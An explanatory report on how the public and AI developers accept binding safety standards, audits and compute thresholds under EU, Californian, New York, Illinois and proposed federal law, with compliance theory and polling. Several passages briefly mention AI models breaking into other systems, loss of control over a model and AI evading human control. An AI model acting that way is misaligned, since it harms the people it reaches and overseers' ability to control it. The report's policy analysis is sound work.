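# Public and industry acceptance of mandatory safety standards, audits and compute rules for AI developers

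## The rules at issue and what it means to accept them

Laws in Europe and the United States now place binding duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws use mandatory safety standards, third-party audits and compute thresholds. Legislatures enacted nearly all of them between 2024 and 2026, and some have not yet taken effect. How long the laws last depends partly on whether voters and the firms accept them. Accepting a rule can mean favouring it, thinking that firms ought to obey it, or just obeying it.

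A mandatory safety standard is a legally binding requirement on how a developer must test, secure or document its models. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's models or practices by a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator. Illinois's SB 315 requires these audits annually from 2028. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a developer, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Crossing a threshold can also create a separate duty, as in the European Union, where a company whose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

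These rules are coercive because regulators can fine a developer that refuses to comply. In some places they can also order it to change its safeguards or take a model off the market. A power to block a release affects a firm's business far more directly than a duty to publish a document, and people who accept one may not accept the other.

### What binds developers in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that models above the 10²⁵ threshold pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine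 a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Act does not require developers to hire an auditor.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Besides the published plan, developers must release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company of this size, so if firms obey SB 53, fear of the fine is unlikely to be the only reason. SB 53 does not require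 audits. Two 2026 state laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the organizations that audit AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois law goes further than both because it will require an outsider to examine a developer's practices every year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

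No federal statute imposes comparable duties. The federal government has mainly tried to limit the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three efforts by the executive branch: an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a legislative framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is an act of Congress, and EPIC disputes that the administration can override state law without one.

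### A voluntary accord and an unfinished bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers:

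1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
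4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

On paper, the accord covers much of what the state laws demand, and its third layer goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. A signatory that dropped its auditor next year would break only a promise. The signatories did agree that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet that quotes the accord at length.

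The most developed attempt to do that is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a much longer discussion draft that they had released in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI. All of these developers would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control over a model and theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work).

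Auditing begins in the second tier, for firms with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the firm had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor could not have a financial stake in the firm or a fee that depended on the result. A firm with a weak framework could easily pass this audit, so firms in the third tier, which starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, would face a harder test. A federally licensed "independent verification organization" would report at least every six months on whether the framework is adequate, meaning whether the firm has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Firms that breached the reporting or audit duties could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per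 day.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, its release or even its use inside the company. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The firm normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait, and it can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones up to ten years in prison. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it.

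The bill's effect on state law has caused the most trouble. Section 9 of the July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule that places "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), issued with the bill, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets, which suggests that "new" does not exempt existing laws. Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and commission their first audits. Read literally, the July text would lift the state duties months before the main federal ones began.

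Trahan changed course on 19 November, releasing a summary of a new version under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this a floor. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites reporting by Politico. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November, so the July wording remains the only complete version. Some of the public argument is still about the June draft. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator attacked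 a three-year preemption clause in the bill at a panel on 1 December, but that limit was in the June draft, and Section 9 as introduced has no end date.

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the various AI bills might be ready for a floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In early December the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into a final law, and no agreement on preemption.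 If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold both chambers.

Crowell & Moring also describe two competing proposals. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans a law that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A survey question about "regulating AI" could refer to any of these, or to a duty to publish a safety plan.

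### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

Support is the easiest to find. A person supports a rule if she says in a survey that she favours it, and she gives up nothing by saying so. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority or rule has the right to be obeyed, whether or not one likes its content. A firm complies if it does what the rule requires, such as hiring the auditor and filing the report, for whatever reason. Normative legitimacy concerns whether the rule is in fact justified. Unlike the other three, it is not a fact about anyone's opinions or behaviour, and popularity alone does not make a rule justified.

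Suppose a developer covered by the Illinois audit rule lobbied against the bill. Its executives think that one state should not supervise a technology sold nationwide, and that the people imposing the audit do not understand the work. In 2028 the company still hires an auditor, opens its files and meets every deadline, because openly defying a statute would alarm its customers and investors. An inspector would record full compliance, but a researcher who interviewed the executives would find that they neither support the rule nor consider it legitimate. Whether the rule is justified would remain an open question, and the answer depends on such things as whether the audits catch real dangers, what they cost and whether the legislature gave the firms a fair hearing.

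One firm might find an audit tiresome and comply only because it could get caught if it didn't. A rival might find the audit just as tiresome but believe that an elected legislature is entitled to demand it. Their compliance records would look identical. The difference would show only under strain, for instance if the state cut its enforcement budget or a competitor began to skimp on its audits. The rival would then have a reason to continue besides the risk of getting caught, though whether such beliefs hold up against commercial pressure is an empirical question.

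The signatories of the White House accord evidently support its four layers and may carry out every one. But the accord contains no commands, so it gives them no coercion to judge rightful or wrongful. If all six companies keep their promises, that will be good evidence that they can tolerate outside auditors, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a federal inspector with the power to fine them.

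Normative legitimacy can also conflict with the other three. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act might well be popular, and firms would have strong reasons to obey it. A critic could still object that an official should not be able to halt a company's work for up to 45 days before a judge can review the decision. The usual reply is that a court case takes too long when the danger is imminent, and that the firm can get a hearing in the meantime. Polls would not resolve this disagreement, since they matter only to the extent that public consent helps justify a rule, and political philosophers dispute that extent.

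### Whose acceptance matters

The public and the regulated firms affect a rule's survival in different ways. Few members of the public will ever have to obey an audit rule for AI developers, but they can influence legislators, who can strengthen a law, underfund it, repeal it or let Congress override it. The state laws have already faced the threat of an override. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the executive order against those laws came less than six months later. Legislators have a reason to defend a safety rule in such a fight if they expect voters to care about it, but otherwise they can trade it away for something else.

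The firms' acceptance matters because these laws depend heavily on what a developer notices and chooses to disclose. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July text, the 72-hour clock starts only when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. The annual auditor is entitled to whatever it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid it to copy documents or take notes, and may black out trade secrets in the published report. These provisions have sensible purposes, since leaked security details would be dangerous, but they also make it easy for a resentful firm to comply with the letter of the rule while telling its auditor as little as possible.

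Firms can also fight a law in court. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement built around notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that contests federal preemption, says the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. This doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but it shows that a law can lose much of its content before anyone has to comply with it.

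Public acceptance of a rule does not make up for a lack of industry acceptance, or vice versa. If voters like a rule but firms resent it, the firms will challenge it in court and do the paperwork grudgingly. If firms are content but the public is not, people may reasonably suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms rather than the public. The accord's plan to let the companies write their own standards invites that suspicion.

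## Theories of why people and firms accept binding rules

The simplest theory of obedience is deterrence theory, which the economist Gary Becker put into mathematical form in 1968. It holds that a firm obeys a rule when the expected punishment for breaking it exceeds the cost of obeying. The expected punishment is the probability that the regulator catches the firm, multiplied by the fine. Legitimacy plays no part in this calculation. Other theorists add a sense of duty to it and try to explain where that duty comes from. Capture theorists instead ask who wanted the rule in the first place.

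### The compliance calculation

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $10 million to obey, and the regulator has a 5 percent chance of finding out if the developer ignores it. The fine would be $150 million, the most that the EU's AI Act allows against a provider of general-purpose models with $5 billion in worldwide turnover. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $150 million, or $7.5 million. Breaking the rule is $2.5 million cheaper than obeying it, so a developer that cares only about money will break it.

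Now suppose the developer's executives believe they ought to obey the law and would give up $4 million to avoid breaking it. Adding that to the $7.5 million in expected fines gives $11.5 million, which is more than the cost of obeying, so they obey. In general, a firm obeys when pF + D > C, where p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, D is the amount its executives would give up to avoid breaking the law, and C is the cost of obeying.

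| Case | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Felt obligation | Total cost of breaking the rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence alone | 5% | $7.5m | $0 | $7.5m | Break |
| Felt obligation added | 5% | $7.5m | $4m | $11.5m | Obey |
| More detection instead | 7% | $10.5m | $0 | $10.5m | Obey |
| More detection, but resentful executives | 6% | $9m | $0.5m | $9.5m | Break |

If the firm felt no obligation to obey, it would break even when the chance of detection was 10/150, or about 6.7 percent, so that chance would have to rise by a third to change the firm's choice. The chance of detection would have to reach about 7.7 percent to make obeying as attractive as the $4 million sense of duty does.

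Where inspectors can see violations from outside, as with a smoking chimney, there is a good argument that a government should hire more inspectors rather than try to build legitimacy, because two or three percentage points can be gained at little expense. The argument is weaker for a duty to report safety incidents, since the evidence of an incident may exist only in the developer's internal logs and messages. Detection also can't make up for a small fine. Under SB 53, a developer certain to pay the $1 million maximum once would still save money by ignoring a duty that would cost $10 million to meet.

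Deterrence theorists can reply that firms also fear losses from lawsuits, angry customers and nervous investors, and that these losses belong in F. They probably do, but researchers need to estimate them independently. If a researcher adds them only after seeing that a firm complied, the theory can explain any behaviour.

A sense of obligation has limits too. In the example, the dutiful firm would keep obeying until the chance of detection fell below 4 percent, so a modest cut in the regulator's budget would not stop it from complying. It would also stop if complying cost more than $11.5 million.

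### Where a sense of duty comes from

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people feel bound to obey authorities that treat them fairly. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about the police, the courts and their own obedience to the law. He questioned 804 of them again a year later, which let him examine whether changes in their attitudes went along with changes in their behaviour. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply, and those who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate. They seemed to care less about winning than about procedural justice, which meant having neutral, honest officials who let them state their views and treated them with respect.

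People can feel a duty to obey a rule without agreeing with it. Tyler gives the example of Americans who fought in Vietnam whether or not they thought the war was wise, because they believed the government was legitimate.

Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2012), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, added the trustworthiness of the government as a second source of this duty and used African survey data to model how the parts are related. They call the sense of obligation "value-based legitimacy" and the compliance that follows from it "behavioral legitimacy". The second label can mislead, because firms also comply out of fear. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, compared legitimacy with the fear of punishment as explanations for whether people obey the law, cooperate with the police and want to give them more power.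 AI regulators need the same distinctions, because a developer can file every required report on time without volunteering any other information.

Tyler's findings may not extend to companies. He studied individuals dealing with the police and courts, and he relied on their own accounts of their behavior. In a company, any sense of duty belongs to the executives, lawyers and engineers. Shareholders or competitors may push them to ignore it. Field studies of other regulated industries have tested whether the theory applies to companies.

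If firms comply partly out of a felt obligation, heavier enforcement can backfire. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that regulating people through threats can weaken their commitment to the rules and to the authorities behind them. The last row of the table shows how this could happen. The regulator raises detection from 5 to 6 percent, which adds $1.5 million to the expected penalty. But its inspectors treat everyone as a suspect, so the felt obligation falls from $4 million to $500,000 and the firm stops complying. Whether real inspections reduce felt obligation that much is an empirical question, and a regulator that carried out the same inspections politely might not reduce it at all.

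### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine deterrence with cooperation. A regulator usually can't tell in advance what kind of firm it faces. Punishing every lapse antagonizes firms that would have fixed the problem willingly, but firms that care only about money will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades.

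Their solution is an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins at the base by explaining the rule and asking the firm to correct the problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, but only because firms believe the regulator is willing to impose the harsher penalties. The approach resembles tit-for-tat in game theory, in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

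The AI laws supply different parts of such a pyramid. SB 53 has little above its civil penalty, so California officials have few options if they fail to persuade a rich developer to comply. The FRONTIER Act, the unfinished federal bill, has more steps, from a notice to fix the problem up to suspension orders and prison. But its emergency orders are only for imminent catastrophic risks, and officials may hesitate to shut down a product that millions of people use. If firms never expect a sanction to be used, it does little to deter them.

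Responsive regulation also requires the regulator to distinguish honest mistakes from evasion. That is fairly easy with a blocked fire exit, but with a disputed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it may take as much expertise as the developer has.

### Self-interest, principle and habit

Fair treatment is only one reason to think a rule appropriate. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. An arrangement has pragmatic legitimacy for people who think it serves their interests, moral legitimacy for people who think it is right, and cognitive legitimacy when it makes sense to people and they take it for granted. A developer might accept a federal audit rule because one national standard is cheaper than several state ones (pragmatic), or because it believes outsiders should check dangerous work (moral). AI audits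 are too new to have the cognitive legitimacy of financial audits. Large listed companies complain about financial audit fees, but hardly any question why an outsider should see their accounts.

Suchman was writing about organizations, but researchers have since applied his idea of legitimacy to practices and governance mechanisms too. He originally described legitimate actions as "desirable, proper, or appropriate". He later recommended dropping "desirable" because it confused legitimacy with status and reputation, and *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter he co-wrote, defines legitimacy by perceived appropriateness alone. This matters for AI rules because most poll questions ask whether people want a rule, which is close to asking whether it is desirable.

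Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish organizations that people simply accept from those that someone has recently examined and found proper, and they consider the first group more secure. A food company's standing is safer with shoppers who never think about it than with inspectors who approve it every year, because an inspection can go badly. Surveys are therefore a poor way to measure this simple acceptance, or cognitive legitimacy, because people who have never questioned a rule start to evaluate it when a pollster asks about it.

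They also distinguish "propriety", an individual's own judgment that something is appropriate, from "validity", the collective judgment. This distinction helps explain why firms comply with rules they dislike. An executive may privately think an audit law is foolish but obey it because courts, investors and the press all treat it as binding. Researchers have paid less attention to how these judgments lead to conduct. According to *From Judgment to Action* (2026), research on legitimacy as a perception has mostly assumed that people support whatever they consider appropriate.

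Regulators without state backing depend even more on acceptance. Black studied such bodies in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, including the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and has no legal mandate. These bodies must motivate firms to change their behaviour without the help of courts or police, and different audiences often want incompatible things from them. The six companies that signed the White House accord will have this problem when they write their joint standards, since standards mild enough for all six to accept may not satisfy the public.

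### Why anyone would owe obedience

The theories so far explain why people believe they should obey, while political theorists ask what could give someone an actual duty to obey a decision she dislikes. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of argument for such a duty. Input arguments base it on the fact that the decision expresses the preferences of her community. Output arguments base it on government's ability to solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

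A defender of SB 53 could make both an input argument, that Californians elected the legislators who passed it, and an output argument, that competing developers won't invest enough in preventing catastrophes on their own. The output argument fails if the law doesn't make anyone safer, and it would weaken if voluntary cooperation under the White House accord turned out to be enough.

Both arguments become harder to make when a decision affects people outside the community that made it. Scharpf was thinking of European economies, where German interest rates could cause unemployment in France although French voters had no say in them. State AI laws raise a similar problem, because a safeguard that Illinois requires may change a model that people use in Texas. Moving the decision to a higher level of government deals with such spillovers, but a uniform rule fits local preferences less well,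 and the dispute over preemption is roughly about this tradeoff. Scharpf also points out that governments compete for mobile firms and tend to shift burdens away from them, even if voters never asked for that. An example would be a state that weakened its audit law to keep a laboratory from leaving.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the vote and the result. It covers whether officials work effectively, answer for their decisions, publish information and listen to the groups affected. Schmidt thinks corrupt, biased or incompetent administration makes people doubt the whole system, including its elections and results, but good administration does little to make up for bad policy or a lack of participation.

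This is hard to reconcile with Tyler, who expects fair procedures to make people more willing to obey. Both views could be right about different people. A developer deals with the regulator every month and would notice a fair hearing, whereas most citizens hear about the regulator only when something goes wrong.

### When firms welcome regulation

Executives may ask for regulation because they sincerely believe in it or because their firms benefit from it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can pay firms subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitute products and fix prices. Established firms have a lot to gain from these favours and are few enough to organize. The costs fall on millions of customers, who each lose too little to bother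 following the details.

Fixed compliance costs are the obvious way a rule could favor larger AI developers. A rule that costs each developer $10 million would take 0.2 percent of revenue from one earning $5 billion, but 2 percent from one earning $500 million. The larger firm might gladly pay if the rule held back its rival, and to outsiders it would appear to accept the rule willingly. Critics have accused AI companies of supporting regulation for this reason.

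The same public support would also fit Suchman's pragmatic legitimacy, since a rule can benefit both the firms it regulates and the public. Aviation safety rules, for example, can help airlines by making passengers less afraid to fly. A researcher would have to examine firms' specific requests to distinguish this explanation from Stigler's. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exempt lower-revenue developers from their heavier duties. These exemptions protect small competitors, so if Stigler is right, large developers will try to remove them. If a large developer defended the exemptions while accepting the duties, that would be hard to explain with his theory, unless the developer gained in some other way, such as by escaping stricter state laws.

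Ayres and Braithwaite also took capture seriously, partly because their approach brings regulators and firms into close contact. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the power to take firms to court themselves.

### Popular rules that may be unjustified

According to GSDRC's *Monitoring and evaluating legitimacy*, researchers who assess normative legitimacy usually check whether an institution has certain features. Empirical researchers may ask those it governs what they believe. Critics of popular AI rules argue that some of the necessary features are missing.

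One objection to relying on popularity is that a majority can violate individual rights. Scharpf argues that a majority vote can't create a duty to obey unless the majority takes the minority's welfare into account. Majorities don't always do so, which is why democracies add guaranteed rights, independent courts and other checks. Frontier developers are a very small minority, and burdening them would have no obvious downside for most voters. Even 80 percent public support for a law would not weaken a company's complaint that being made to publish statements about its products interferes with free speech, or that an order stopping its work before a judge can review the case denies it due process.

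Constitutional limits raise a separate problem, because a government body can adopt a popular rule without having the authority to do so. If Congress validly preempts a state law, support from the state's voters doesn't restore it. Popularity also doesn't give a president the power to cancel state laws.

Critics also say regulators don't understand the technology. An official who picks the wrong safety test may miss the real danger while making developers spend money on one that doesn't exist. The rule would then fail on output grounds even if every voter had wanted it. Voters generally know less about AI than the official does.

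Defenders of democratic regulation reply that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If legislators don't, developers will, and people who never agreed to the risk will bear it anyway. Voters can remove a legislator but not a chief executive. Defenders add that courts and constitutional rights are part of democracy, so a developer that thinks a law violates its rights can sue. Developers know more than officials, but they also have billions of dollars at stake. Defenders see reporting and audit duties as a sensible response to officials' ignorance because they give the government information it lacks.

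This reply makes a good case that legislatures are entitled to act, but a weaker one that any particular rule is justified, and it supports some rules better than others. A mistaken reporting duty wastes money until the legislature repeals it, whereas a company suspended by mistake could lose its customers before anyone corrects the error. Suspensions therefore need better evidence and faster review than reporting duties do.

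Under this reply, statutes also carry more weight than polls. Scharpf describes a tradition, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which the results of public debate under fair procedures are presumed reasonable, even though they may be mistaken. Legislative hearings can at least approximate such a debate, while people can answer a survey about compute thresholds without having debated them or even heard of them before.

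### Predictions for AI rules

These theories are useful only if some result would count against them. The table applies each one to AI.

| Theory | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Developers neglect costly duties when fines are small or violations are hard to detect. | Developers keep meeting such duties although they have little to lose by stopping. |
| Procedural justice | Developers that got a fair hearing cooperate more, even if they opposed the rule. | Fair treatment makes no difference among firms that face the same penalties. |
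| Responsive regulation | Warnings backed by escalating sanctions produce more compliance than immediate fines or persuasion alone. | Either of the simpler strategies works as well. |
| Cognitive legitimacy | Developers stop questioning audits as they become routine, including developers that gain nothing from them. | Objections remain as strong after years of routine audits. |
| Input and output legitimacy | People feel less bound by a rule if no elected body approved it or if it fails to reduce danger. | Neither fact changes their sense of obligation. |
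| Throughput legitimacy | An auditing scandal lowers public acceptance more than a clean record raises it. | Good and bad administration have effects of similar size. |
| Capture | Large developers back rules that hurt smaller rivals and oppose exemptions for them. | Large developers back rules that cost them more than their rivals and bring no offsetting benefit. |

A cut in enforcement would be a particularly good test of felt obligation. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example loses staff, and the chance of detection falls from 7 percent to 5 percent. Both the dutiful developer and the one that cares only about money obey at 7 percent, but only the dutiful one would still obey at 5 percent. If both stopped, the felt obligation was worth less than $2.5 million to the dutiful developer, even if its executives had claimed a stronger one in interviews.

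## What opinion polls show

In polls, large majorities of Americans support binding safety rules for AI developers, seldom less than 60 percent and sometimes as much as 90 percent. Nearly all of these polls measure whether people support the rules, not whether they see them as legitimate. The size of the majority also depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. For example, the same sample of voters can appear to want a ban on more powerful AI or to reject one by three to one.

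Six American polls supply most of the evidence. The most detailed is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, wrote and ran itself. The polling company Verasight also paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* summarizes a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the Fox News poll (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports the main result of the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll.

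| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | What respondents favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac (Claims Journal) | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 adults | Safety before innovation | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Mandatory standards over a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
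| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% to 11% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025; U.S. adults | Keeping safety and data-security rules over developing AI as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public interest over promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris (MediaPost) | Published October 2026; voters | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% |

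### Safety standards

Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed the technology down. A vast majority said yes, according to Claims Journal, and 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before the companies signed the White House accord, so the poll doesn't measure opinion of the signed accord.

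The AI Policy Institute's poll described the standards more fully. Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Only 8 percent chose the "no regulation" option, which placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. But the question described the standards by the disasters they are meant to prevent, and no law can guarantee preventing them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it, which is much less than the question described.

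They may also want more government involvement than current laws provide. In another of the institute's questions, 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. But under both SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each developer writes its own safety framework.

When respondents don't have to choose, though, many want the companies to take part. Fox News found that 54 percent would give a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the tech industry, 51 percent to the federal government and 39 percent to state governments. In Gallup's poll, 54 percent said the government should write the rules and 53 percent said companies should work together on a shared set, so some people evidently picked both. Only 16 percent would let each company write its own. The White House accord's jointly written standards might satisfy some of that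 53 percent, although Gallup polled them before the accord.

Gallup's 80 percent is weaker evidence of support for new laws than it looks. Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" rules for AI safety and data security, which implies that adequate rules already existed, though no federal statute imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that Gallup did not explore which rules people wanted to keep. The Fox News question is even vaguer because it refers to the public interest, which few people would admit to opposing.

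Support varies more by age than by party. In the Fox poll, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put the public interest first, compared with 66 percent of voters under 30 and 88 percent of those 65 or older. The AI Policy Institute found that half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. It also found a five-point gap between the parties on mandatory standards. The sample included about 340 Republicans, and if Democrats were about as numerous, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly six points, so the parties may not differ on this at all.

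### Audits and outside testing

Outside testing is at least as popular as standards. In Verasight's poll, 89 percent supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them, and the same share supported requiring companies to disclose their safety-test results. More than half strongly supported each measure.

People seem to prefer independent experts to government testers. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent the company. Among the AI Policy Institute's questions on federal oversight, the least popular proposal was national-security testing of the most capable models, with 59 percent in favor and 23 percent opposed. This is encouraging for laws that rely on private auditors, such as SB 315 in Illinois, but less so for proposals that would have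 officials run the tests.

The audits in these laws differ from the ones in the polls, however. Verasight and Gallup asked about experts examining an AI system before its release. The yearly audits in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act cover a developer's practices instead, so a model could be released months before either audit took place. The polls therefore show support for something more demanding than most of the enacted rules, which is weak evidence that people approve of the milder version. The questions also didn't mention that the developer would normally choose and pay the auditor, which might matter to people who distrust the industry.

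Verasight's 89 percent is partly due to the answer options it offered. Its published results for the disclosure question have no "not sure" category, and the four levels of support and opposition add up to 100 percent. The AI Policy Institute found 71 percent in favor of mandatory safety testing before release, 13 percent against and 16 percent unsure. Without the unsure group, support would be 85 percent. Most of the apparent difference between the two polls might therefore come from people who have no opinion but pick an answer when they have to.

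### Compute thresholds and chip controls

None of the questions described here mentions training compute. Pollsters ask about the "most powerful" or "most advanced" systems, and most respondents want rules for those. A compute threshold is one way to decide which systems belong in that group, but a person could favour strict rules for powerful AI and still think that training compute is a poor measure of power. So there is no good polling evidence on whether the public accepts compute thresholds. Respondents asked to choose between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would probably be guessing.

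In an AI Policy Institute survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls, which restrict the sale of AI hardware and software to foreign adversaries. This was the survey's widest partisan gap. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support coordinating safety standards with allies, which 55 percent of respondents supported and 26 percent opposed. Export controls govern access to compute, but they apply to chip sellers and their foreign customers. Support for them therefore does not show that voters want American developers to file safety reports once their chip use passes a threshold.

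### State laws and federal preemption

In June the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose among three arrangements for state AI laws. Sixteen percent would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes federal legislation, and 20 percent would let them set their own rules with no such limit. The rest were unsure. Even among Republicans, only 20 percent would bar states from regulating AI.

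The institute adds the second and third groups together and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. That is correct only until Congress acts, because the largest group chose an arrangement that ends then. Adding that group to the 16 percent gives 66 percent who appear willing to let federal law take over at some point, so supporters of a single national rulebook can cite this poll almost as easily as opponents of one can.

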